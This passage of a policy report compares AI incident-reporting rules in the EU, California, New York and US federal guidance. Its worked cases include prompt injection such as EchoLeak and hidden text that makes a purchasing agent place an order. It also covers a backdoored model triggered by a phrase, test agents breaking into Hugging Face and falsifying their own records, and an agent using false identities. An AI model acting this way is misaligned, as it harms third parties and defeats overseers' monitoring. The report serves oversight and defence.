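| Recipient | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authority | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential material | Same | Exempt from public records requests | Unclear from legal summaries |
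| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each member state | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* identifies who receives the New York reports, and eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* lists the penalties. According to IRMI, private individuals cannot sue under the RAISE Act. A developer covered by all these laws would presumably follow New York's 72-hour deadline, except where California allows only 24 hours or the Code allows only two days.

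### An assistant leaks a firm's email

An AI office assistant might follow hidden instructions, as Copilot did in the EchoLeak demonstration, and leak a firm's confidential email to a stranger. California's law does not require a report in this case, because nobody is hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion. The result should be the same in New York, whose definitions closely follow California's.

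In the EU, Article 73 would not apply, because answering office questions isn't a high-risk use. Article 55 might apply if the email contained personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right in EU law. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives privacy violations as an example of a reportable fundamental-rights incident in financial services, although the draft guidance covers only high-risk systems. If the email contained only a price list, Article 55 would apply only if the email caused "serious harm to property", which emails rarely do.

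Even if Article 55 applies, the reporting duty falls on the model's developer. For Copilot, the developer was OpenAI, but Microsoft had the logs. The developer may not learn of the leak unless its customer mentions it.

Older laws are more useful here. A leaked medical file is a personal data breach under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose reporting duty applies alongside the AI Act's. The organisation responsible for the data normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority and must tell anyone the breach puts at high risk.

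### Someone steals a model's weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Other developers and the authorities would want to know about the theft at once. Under SB 53, however, the developer has to report it only if someone dies or is injured as a result. That may happen months later, when a report is of little use for prevention, or never.

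SB 53's section on whistleblowers has a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident, which also counts unauthorised access to weights that results in damage to or loss of property. Stolen weights might well qualify, since the law elsewhere counts intangible property. But this definition only helps to decide which employees the whistleblower rules cover, and doesn't extend the developer's duty to report. The legislature could fix much of this problem by adding the wording on property to the definition used for reporting.

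The EU does better, at least for developers that signed the Code. The Code lists the exfiltration of model weights among the serious cybersecurity breaches that signatories are to report within five days. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that a theft with no further consequences is not a serious incident, because the Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity. The AI Office could reply that losing a model worth billions is serious harm to property.

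### An agent under test breaks into another company

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under California's law, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI reached a similar conclusion after reviewing the law's four kinds of incident. Three clearly did not apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

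It is arguable whether the incident fits the fourth kind, deception of the developer. METR found that agents had falsified parts of their own records, which looks like deception. It is harder to say whether this happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", because OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, not false records. The deception would also have to show a materially increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. A developer's lawyers could dispute either point beyond the 15-day reporting period.

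In the EU, the Code, which OpenAI has signed, lists cyberattacks among the breaches to report within five days. Recital 115, an explanatory passage in the Act, also refers to serious incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use, which suggests that incidents during testing can count. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market. A background paper by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a report that one of the attacking models was public and the other unreleased. The Act might therefore cover only the public model, even though both took part in the same attack. That would be odd, because developers are most likely to switch off safeguards when they test unreleased models.

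### Nobody has to warn the victim

None of the four rules requires a developer to tell the company or person harmed, or to warn other developers. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders, OpenAI could have complied with all four without contacting Hugging Face. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must inform the provider immediately if it sees a serious danger, according to *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide*. The requirement would help a developer learn of failures in its customers' offices, but it doesn't apply to an ordinary office assistant.

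California's emergency office can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but not to other developers or victims. From 1 January 2027 the office must also publish an anonymized annual summary that omits anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. A developer could therefore learn of a rival's incident up to a year later, with too little detail to act on.

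### What the authorities have received

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public count of reports under any of these laws. Californian developers file through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the first annual summary is not yet due. New York's law has not taken effect. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, describes a reporting template that the Commission has published for Article 55, but no reports appear to have been published, so it is unclear whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office.

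California's first summary will be hard to interpret. If it lists no incidents, that could mean that little went wrong, that developers failed to report, or that nothing reached the threshold of deaths and billion-dollar losses. If it lists one or two, the "anonymized and aggregated" information will either reveal very little or make the companies easy to guess.

### Attempts to widen California's duty

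SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours any event that demonstrably increased the risk of great harm, including the theft or escape of a model's weights. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake. The summer's events support his view, although he could be expected to defend his original bill.

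In September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' advice was due by 16 November and could be the basis for a special session of the legislature.

In August, OpenAI had asked for the law to require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well. However, the quoted proposal is for a duty to monitor, so a developer could comply without telling anyone what it found.

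*California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in November under an older law, California's Unfair Competition Law. The suit alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and Bonta says the company misled the public about it. He also complained that OpenAI had given too little detail about dozens of other incidents. If he wins, developers will have a reason to test more carefully, but a lawsuit filed four months after the attack cannot replace early notice.

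### Senator Warner's bill

The United States has no equivalent federal duty. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (US Senate, 2026), would create a voluntary system. The published text still has blanks for the bill number and committee.

Under the bill, companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers could report confirmed or suspected incidents to NIST. NIST would link reports of the same incident under one identifier, look for causes and maintain a public database. It would withhold the names of those affected unless they agreed to publication. The reports themselves would be exempt from federal and state disclosure laws, and submitting a report would not waive legal protections such as trade secrecy.

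Warner's definitions are much wider than California's. A safety incident is an event that "materially increases" the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment. Security incidents include events that materially increase someone's ability to manipulate a system and so undermine the confidentiality of that system or a connected one. The leaked email would qualify, and the stolen weights and the agent's break-in very probably would too. Near misses could also qualify, but nobody would be required to report any of these incidents.

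"Materially increases" is vague, and the bill would give NIST 180 days to publish examples. Vagueness matters less in a voluntary scheme than in one with fines, because a company that misreads the term faces no fine. The bill would also require NIST to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident. This should catch errors, but it also lets the developer argue for a more favorable description.

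The bill would also require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Developers that failed to comply within seven days of a warning would face fines of at least $100,000 a day. In a pilot programme lasting at least three years, the agency would share information about threats, including attempts to copy models, with AI companies that serve the federal government. The California and New York laws do not provide for sending such warnings to companies.

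### The case for compulsory reporting

California's legislature explained in SB 53 that it acted mainly because, although some developers already published safety information voluntarily, not all did so consistently or in enough detail. Officials also need prompt notice to respond to a new danger. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* likewise argued that governments need to be alerted to critical incidents.

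The Medicare breach supports the case for mandatory reporting, since only OpenAI knew about it and delayed telling the agency. A voluntary system relies on disclosure by the organisation with the most to lose from publicity. It can also penalise honesty, since a developer that discloses its failures may look worse than a rival that hides similar ones. A duty that applies to all developers reduces that disadvantage.

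Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that reports of real failures would help governments choose better rules for AI. Regulating too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people unprotected. They also say that California will need to ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. Several of the paper's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the emergency office that receives the incident reports.

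This argument supports a wider duty than SB 53 contains. A law that requires reports only after deaths or billion-dollar losses will produce very little evidence before the disaster it is supposed to help prevent. The high threshold does keep the burden on developers small and spare officials from sorting through thousands of minor faults. But a developer needs only a few sentences to report a break-in at another company, and an office that cannot read a few dozen such reports a year would be of little help in a catastrophe.

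### Testing the Forum's cautions

These laws make it possible to test the three warnings about reporting rules in the Frontier Model Forum's slides, which NIST published in May.

The laws require little analysis at the start, which eases the concern that deadlines are too short for proper analysis. California and New York require only four items in a report: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. California lets developers amend a report later, the EU's Code calls for updates, and Article 73 allows an incomplete first report.

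The objection is stronger when a developer has to decide whether an event qualifies. Investigators might need weeks to judge whether a model's deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. In California, a developer that hasn't finished deciding can say that it has not yet "discovered" an incident, so the 15 days have not begun. New York's standard of reasonable belief makes that excuse harder to use, but it also makes developers decide on weaker evidence, and a proposed 24-hour rule would make them decide sooner. A simpler trigger, such as any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, would solve much of the problem without a longer deadline.

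None of these deadlines limits how long a developer takes to notice an incident, which accounted for most of the delay in the Medicare case. A strict deadline that starts at discovery could discourage developers from searching their old records, unless the law also requires monitoring, as OpenAI proposed.

The Forum also fears that voluntarily exchanging warnings could accidentally trigger reporting duties. This seems unlikely in California. If Google told Anthropic through the Forum that a jailbreak worked on Claude, Anthropic would have learned of a vulnerability, which is not a critical safety incident. In New York, a warning could give a company reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, but only if the warning concerned something as serious as a death. A company ought to report a death caused by its model, even if it learns of the death from a rival.

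Companies have more reason to worry about what happens to the information they share. SB 53 exempts reports to the emergency office from public records requests, but not warnings sent to other developers. It also lacks the statement, included in the Commission's template, that a report is not an admission of fault. A cautious lawyer who has read about Bonta's suit might therefore advise a company to share less. Warner's bill would protect voluntary reports to NIST from disclosure, but its section on incident reports does not provide immunity from lawsuits.

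The Forum's remaining concern, that governments may mistake a reporting mandate for the ability to respond, has the most support in the texts. SB 53's preamble says that reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". The law requires the emergency office to review developers' reports and summarise them once a year. It gives the office no power to order a repair or suspend a model, and the bill appropriated no money for the work. The office runs the state's cybersecurity centre, so its staff know how to handle an attack on a computer network and could contact a victim, but the law does not require them to.

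New York has given the job to a new office in the department that supervises banks and insurers. Those companies already report cybersecurity incidents to the department within 72 hours, so it has relevant experience, but it still needs to find people who understand AI models. The European Commission has stronger formal powers. It can demand information, evaluate a model and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. It has not yet shown publicly how quickly it would use those powers after a report.

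## CISA's playbook and the planned AI information centre

European, Californian and New York law requires some AI developers to report incidents, while the US federal government has mostly asked for reports. In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, published a voluntary procedure for reporting attacks on AI systems to the government. Six months later the White House ordered a permanent centre for sharing warnings about such attacks, which does not appear to have opened.

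CISA developed the procedure through two tabletop exercises, in June and September 2024, in which participants talked through an invented AI security incident. CISA says about 150 specialists from government, industry and international partners took part. The exercises were meant to show how AI incidents differ from conventional ones and where companies and agencies could work together, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

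CISA wrote the resulting *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) mainly for its partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group through which it plans defences with companies and other governments. Organisations outside the group can use it too. It doesn't cover AI safety, by which CISA means risks to life, health, property or the environment. That boundary is awkward because an attacker who poisons a hospital's model creates both a security problem and a danger to patients.

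### One report of a poisoned model

Suppose the insurer rebuilds its claims assistant on an openly released model downloaded from a public site. Its security team then finds that the assistant has been sending customers' files to an unfamiliar web address, but only when a letter contains a certain odd phrase. This looks like a backdoor, but the team can't tell whether it came from the developer's training data, the download site or the insurer's own fine-tuning.

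The insurer emails CISA, whose checklist for such reports has nine headings. The insurer could fill in at least six.

| Information CISA asks for | What the insurer could send |
|---|---|
| What happened, and how sure the sender is | Suspicious activity seen first-hand; poisoning suspected but unconfirmed |
| How the sender detected it | The web address, the times of the connections and the hash of the model file |
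| The AI system affected | The model's name, version and source, and the software around it |
| Who was affected | The number of customers, the kind of data lost and the systems the model could reach |
| What the sender has done about it | Took the assistant offline and went back to the previous model |
| Technical data | The phrase that triggers the behaviour and the assistant's output |

The other headings cover network weaknesses, the wider effects and the attacker's identity, and the insurer may know little about these. CISA accepts incomplete reports and wants companies to share "early and often". This is the right policy, because the cause of an AI failure can take a long time to find.

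CISA first triages the report, deciding how urgent it is and who should examine it. Staff then try to validate it, perhaps by downloading the same version of the model and giving it the phrase. They also compare it with other reports, remove identifying details and add what they know from elsewhere, a step called enrichment. If a hospital running the same model has reported traffic to the same web address, the insurer's fine-tuning is probably not to blame, which neither organisation could have worked out alone.

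CISA can then notify victims, give other organisations ways to detect the attack, act against the attacker's servers or publish a warning. Its ability to notify victims helps because none of the reporting laws requires a developer to do so. But CISA doesn't promise to notify anyone, and its fact sheet on the playbook sets no deadline for any of these steps.

The insurer can limit how far the report travels by using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels common among security teams:

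- RED restricts the information to the individuals who receive it.
- AMBER lets recipients share it within their organisation and with its clients, if they need to know. A stricter version excludes the clients.
- GREEN lets them share it with the wider security community but not publish it.
- CLEAR lets anyone share it.

These labels are not legally binding, but by convention a recipient who wants to share something more widely has to ask the sender. An overcautious label can therefore delay a repair. If the insurer marks its whole report AMBER, CISA will probably have to ask before sending it to the model's developer, who is best placed to retrain the model.

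The insurer would do better to split the report. It could mark the hash and the web address CLEAR, so that anyone can check for the same file, and mark its customers' details RED. The trigger phrase needs a label between CLEAR and RED. The developer needs the phrase to test a repair, but publishing it would let anyone set off the backdoor in copies still running.

### No public record of use

There appears to be no public account of a company using the playbook in a real incident. This is weak evidence that none has, because CISA anonymises what it receives and companies rarely publicise their breaches. CISA helped issue the September 2026 advisory that accused Chinese companies of copying American models, but no public information links that advisory to the playbook.

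The attack on Hugging Face suggests what the playbook might add. In its checklist, CISA asks for the kind of technical indicators that Hugging Face left out of its public notice. If Hugging Face had sent them to CISA on the day of the notice, and CISA had passed them to the large AI developers at once, OpenAI might have traced the attack to its own agents sooner. However, CISA would have had to act very quickly while short of staff. In February, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency was trying to fill its "depleted ranks".

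The playbook would have been less useful in May, when an OpenAI team saw test agents using the internet without permission. The more serious cases of this kind would probably count as control incidents under US guidance of October 2026, but CISA's older checklist is mostly designed for describing incidents that involve an attacker.

### What the 2015 act protects

Before a company sends a report, its lawyers will want to know who could use it against the company. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency, answers much of that question. The act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government and one another for a cybersecurity purpose, even if other laws would prohibit it. An indicator is, roughly, information that helps to identify or describe a threat, such as the web address in the insurer's report.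 A defensive measure, such as a filter, detects or blocks a threat.

Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) and CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Participant Protections* list the main protections. Companies are exempt from antitrust liability for exchanging this information. Journalists and competitors can't obtain it through freedom-of-information requests. Sharing it doesn't waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection, and the act limits how regulators can use it. The act also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing, but CISA's fact sheet ties this protection to information sent through the Department of Homeland Security's official process, so a company should check that its chosen channel qualifies.

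The act covers information about AI only if it counts as an indicator or a defensive measure. The hash, the web address and the trigger phrase should all qualify. A developer's discovery that its model deceives testers probably would not qualify if no attacker was involved.

It is less clear whether the act covers warnings about distillation. The antitrust exemption could help rival developers exchange them, but the act doesn't count conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service as a threat. A warning about stolen payment cards or forged identities would more clearly qualify than one about customers who train models on the answers they paid for.

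### Whether the act is still in force

Congress authorised the act for ten years and has since renewed it for short periods. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, when the federal government shut down. On 12 November, Congress renewed it until 30 January 2026. After a second, shorter lapse, President Trump signed another renewal on 3 February. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) describes that renewal as retroactive to the original expiry date.

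A further extension keeps the act in force through 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It will then lapse unless Congress renews it again. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but by early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

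Thirty-five business associations have urged Congress to keep the ten-year extension, arguing that quick sharing depends on legal certainty. But the first lapse's effect on sharing "appears to have been limited", according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*, possibly because companies expected Congress to restore the protections. A long lapse could have a greater effect, particularly on companies without an established habit of sharing, which probably include many that use AI.

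### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

The 2015 act protects technical details, but companies and officials also need to discuss broader problems, such as what would happen if banks and hospitals all relied on a model that turned out to be poisoned. For almost 20 years they held such talks in the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). US law normally requires committees that advise the government to meet in public, but CIPAC's councils were exempt.

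In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), and some industries stopped discussing sensitive matters with the government. The oil and gas industry, for example, withheld the findings of its cyber working group, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the national security think tank FDD.

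On 1 July 2026 the department set up a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Its meetings can also be private. Industries used to choose their own representatives, but the director of CISA now has the final say over who joins. CISA can also convene councils that cut across industries, and *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a CyberScoop opinion piece by a former CISA employee, suggests AI threats as a possible subject. Such councils would suit AI better than the old arrangement, since a bank, a hospital and a power company may all use the same model. ANCHOR-CI will last two years unless the department renews it.

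Accounts differ on whether companies lost legal protection under ANCHOR-CI. FDD's brief says it keeps CIPAC's protections, but Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections. The Smart Cities Dive report quotes the security chief of the health industry's information centre, who says companies had relied on CIPAC's legal protections to speak candidly.

The two sides may mean different things by "protection". The former CISA employee says CIPAC's main legal benefit was its exemption from public-meeting rules, which ANCHOR-CI also has. He adds that the exemption never shielded records from freedom-of-information requests, though many people thought it did. Some of the lost protection may therefore have been weaker than companies believed. Either way, a company that wants to share technical details of an attack would be safer relying on the 2015 act while it remains in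 force.

### The AI-ISAC plan

Many American industries share security warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body that usually serves one sector, such as water or finance. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across all critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security was to create it with the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

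In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that there was no timetable for the centre. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that the plan was then a "pre-decisional memo" with several options. Andersen said the government wanted to avoid duplicating private groups and to get the design right so that industry wouldn't later build "a separate, parallel group". But waiting carries the same risk, because the Frontier Model Forum's members had been exchanging warnings under their own agreement since March 2025, before the government announced its plan.

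The government does not appear to have announced a launch or a timetable since then. A private organisation also calls itself the AI-ISAC, so a reference to an operating "AI-ISAC" does not mean that the government's centre has opened.

It has also become less clear who would lead the work. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators, but CISA was absent from the project (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later the agency was still missing from public discussion of the task force, and experts warned that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*).

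### Gold Eagle

The government did set up a different AI clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, announced in July 2026. It handles flaws that AI systems find in ordinary software. Advanced models can find such flaws faster than people can fix them, and several companies may report the same one. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), officials want Gold Eagle to stop companies wasting effort on duplicates, and to have engineers from industry and government confirm, rank and repair the flaws.

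The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage Gold Eagle under an executive order that Trump signed in June. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it screens incoming reports and removes duplicates. Qualifying reports then go into VINCE, the platform CISA already used to coordinate private disclosure to software makers.

A bug in the gateway the insurer's supplier uses could go through Gold Eagle, but the programme would be poorly suited to the poisoned model, which an ordinary patch can't repair. Gold Eagle therefore doesn't replace the AI-ISAC, although some of the same companies would presumably take part in both. Gold Eagle also relies on the 2015 act. In July, industry associations told House leaders that the administration had made clear the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" if the act expired.

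### Does AI need its own centre?

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that a new centre is unnecessary. It says that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created separate centres for phishing or malicious software. It adds that existing centres already discuss AI threats, exchange warnings through a national council and know their members' needs, and that the government could share any intelligence about AI threats with them today. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre might compete with it for members and attention, but its last point is strong after more than a year without a launch.

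Supporters of a new centre say that AI security affects every sector, so bodies organised by sector are a poor fit for it. Others want the government to treat AI as its own sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that called for this, with CISA as the lead agency protecting models and data centres. Sector status would give AI companies access to more federal help and make a centre of their own seem natural. But a centre built mainly for AI companies might neglect the banks and hospitals that use their models.

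IT-ISAC's case is most convincing when attackers merely use AI, because a bank that receives a phishing email needs much the same warning whether a person or a model wrote it. But when the AI system itself is attacked, the insurer might report its poisoned model to the finance industry's centre, and the hospital might report the same model to the health industry's. Someone would then have to connect the two reports and tell the model's developer, which might belong to neither centre.

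The existing centres could probably do this if they agreed on a common way to identify models and a contact at each developer. That would be quicker than founding a new organisation and persuading companies to trust it. A separate centre would be worthwhile if the existing ones couldn't attract both AI developers and the organisations that use their models, or lacked staff who could test a suspect model.

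## The US practices of October 2026 and their definition of an incident

CISA designed its 2025 playbook mostly for incidents with an attacker, but OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal without anyone telling them to. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice for cases like these. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices may also apply to deployers.

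"Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's new name for AI. ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order told federal agencies to use the term in official communications and non-statutory documents. So an "SI agent" is what earlier guidance called an AI agent, and the name doesn't imply that it is smarter than people. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

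The ten practices fall into five stages. To prepare, a developer limits what its agents can reach, rehearses its response and starts a run only if senior leaders accept the risk. To detect incidents, it watches for unexpected activity and checks that agents can't fool or disable the monitors. To respond, it saves the evidence and stops the agents involved. To recover, it rebuilds the system and tests its controls before any agent runs again. The fifth stage, reporting to affected parties, the government and the public, continues throughout the incident.

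### Evidence, restart and notice

In the National Law Review, the law firm Epstein Becker Green summarises the later stages. The evidence to save includes the model's weights, intermediate versions from training, the test environment, network logs and any tool calls that the safeguards rejected, which show what an agent tried before it found something that worked. The logs should be hard to tamper with and detailed enough to reconstruct each agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI lost such evidence in July by rebuilding a damaged system.

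People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. This seems wise, because a model may share the blind spots of closely related models. METR used OpenAI's own models to help analyse the OpenAI agents' transcripts, and under this practice it would also have needed a check by another company's model. The developer should also examine similar agents, in case they took part or their controls failed in the same way.

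Before restarting, the developer rebuilds from versions it has verified, and patches or reports any flaws the agent exploited. It confirms that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. It then checks that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's steps, and records what risk it has accepted. A replay has the same weakness as a fixed attack in a security test. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, proposes a better test, which is that the controls also survive "a comparable challenge".

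Incidents during training need more care, because the model may learn from the developer's response. Suppose a developer penalises an agent each time a monitor catches it leaving its test environment. The agent may learn to stay inside or to avoid the monitor. The practices therefore call for recovery that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect later.

The developer should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including organisations it passed through to reach others. It should also give their responders timelines and transcripts. None of the EU, Californian and New York reporting laws requires this much. Transcripts would have helped Hugging Face work out what its intruders wanted.

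A developer first meets its legal duties to the government, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. It can then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it entered. According to The Vanguard USA, the last practice is for developers to inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. Like the EU's "without undue delay", this wording leaves much to the developer's judgment.

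The practices are voluntary, but Epstein Becker Green expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. If so, a developer that ignored them might have to explain why in court. The firm also notes that the document doesn't mention legal privilege, and advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct their investigations to protect the findings. This ordinary legal advice could make companies slower to give transcripts to victims who might sue them.

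### What counts as a control incident

In a control incident, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator set. These limits may define the agent's task or keep people in charge of the agent. They may also be implicit, so an agent can break a rule against impersonating strangers even if the operator never wrote it down. The actions don't have to affect anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but didn't become one.

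An organisation using the US definition might record ten incidents from the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, while one that counts only harmful events would record none. According to Eurasia Review, agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm in any of the runs. The article treats the episode as a near miss. Under the US definition it looks more like a control incident, because the agent had already deceived a real person and the definition doesn't require harm.

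The agencies distinguish a control incident, whose source is an AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, whose target is a system or its information. One event can be both, as the attack on Hugging Face was. A control incident can also be unrelated to computer security, for example if an agent moves machinery, contacts outsiders or spends money without authorisation.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. If an agent follows a prompt injection, or acts on a backdoor that someone deliberately put in the model, the agencies treat its action as instructed and do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. EchoLeak therefore falls outside the definition, even though neither Microsoft nor the employee wanted what Copilot did.

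This exclusion is defensible because an agent that exceeds its task unprompted may need different repairs from one that an attacker steers, and security teams already have guidance on attackers. But the agencies don't describe the category consistently. In its press release four days later, the NSA (2026) defined control incidents as significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the user's intent". A hijacked agent fits that definition, so a company that had read only the press release would probably count EchoLeak as a control incident.

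### The same purchase with and without planted text

Suppose the insurer tests an agent that compares prices for office equipment. The agent is allowed to collect offers but not to place orders. It has a login to several suppliers' sites so that it can see the insurer's discounts, but the login also lets it place orders. One night it orders 40 laptops for $60,000.

In one version, the supplier's page says the price expires at midnight. The agent, which has been told to find the cheapest laptops, concludes that waiting would waste money and places the order. This is a control incident, and the agencies include unauthorised financial transactions among their examples.

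In the other version, the page contains a line, invisible to human readers, that tells purchasing agents to complete the order, and the agent does so. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* calls this agent hijacking, a type of indirect prompt injection. The laptops, price and login are the same as before, but the purchase now counts as an instructed action.

The next morning, the insurer's staff find a confirmation email and a charge, which look the same in both versions. The agent's log may record the page's address but not its contents, and somebody may have removed the hidden line overnight. The agent's explanation may mention only the midnight deadline. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, an injection counted as successful only if the agent's answer showed no sign of it, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that no injection occurred.

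The agent might have placed the order even without the hidden line, so finding the line wouldn't prove that it caused the order. If the insurer saved the page and the agent's other inputs, it can run the agent many times in a sealed copy of the site, with the line and without it. If the agent places the order in 60 of 100 runs with the line and 2 of 100 without it, the line is very probably the main cause. If the figures are 60 and 55, the agent would probably have ordered the laptops anyway, and the insurer has both a control incident and an attempted attack to deal with. If they are 60 and 30, the incident would be hard to classify, and the agencies' phrase "primary cause" leaves that to the investigators' judgement.

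Ordinary sales language causes another difficulty. A seller may write "Order now to keep this price" for human shoppers, and the agent may take it as an instruction. The resulting purchase counts as uninstructed, because the operator didn't give that instruction and the seller isn't an adversary. If the seller wrote the same words to catch purchasing agents, the purchase would count as instructed, but no experiment on the agent can reveal the seller's intent.

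A wrong diagnosis would lead to the wrong repair. If the insurer blames the page when the agent was at fault, it may block that supplier and restart an agent that will place an order somewhere else. If it blames the agent when the page was at fault, it may rewrite the agent's instructions but leave the hidden line in place to mislead other companies' agents. In either case, the insurer should therefore start by suspending the login, trying to cancel the order, and saving the page and the logs. It also has to be careful about whom it tells, because the supplier may be the attacker or a victim whose page someone altered.

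Companies may also prefer to say that an agent was hijacked, because a developer whose agent spent money unprompted has to admit that its model is unreliable. The exclusion could add to that temptation by giving the developer a reason to leave the event out of its voluntary reports to CAISSI. Allowing reports marked "cause unknown" would reduce the problem, because the developer could send the facts before deciding who was to blame.

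### NIST's workshop report

On 2 November, NIST published Internal Report 8621, its account of the May workshop on incident response. According to NIST's notice announcing the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere took part. They confirmed several difficulties that speakers had described, including monitoring that misses prompt injection and incidents that nobody can reproduce. Participants also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may happen faster than people can react, as MeriTalk reports.

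Some of the other gaps are more organisational than technical. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* says participants wanted better control of the accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use, consistent terms for classifying incidents, and common formats for reporting them. Procurement can also create gaps. If the insurer bought its purchasing agent through a reseller, it might have no direct contract with the developer and no right to see the developer's records. Participants therefore called for contracts that include audit rights, duties to notify customers of incidents, and commitments to provide evidence.

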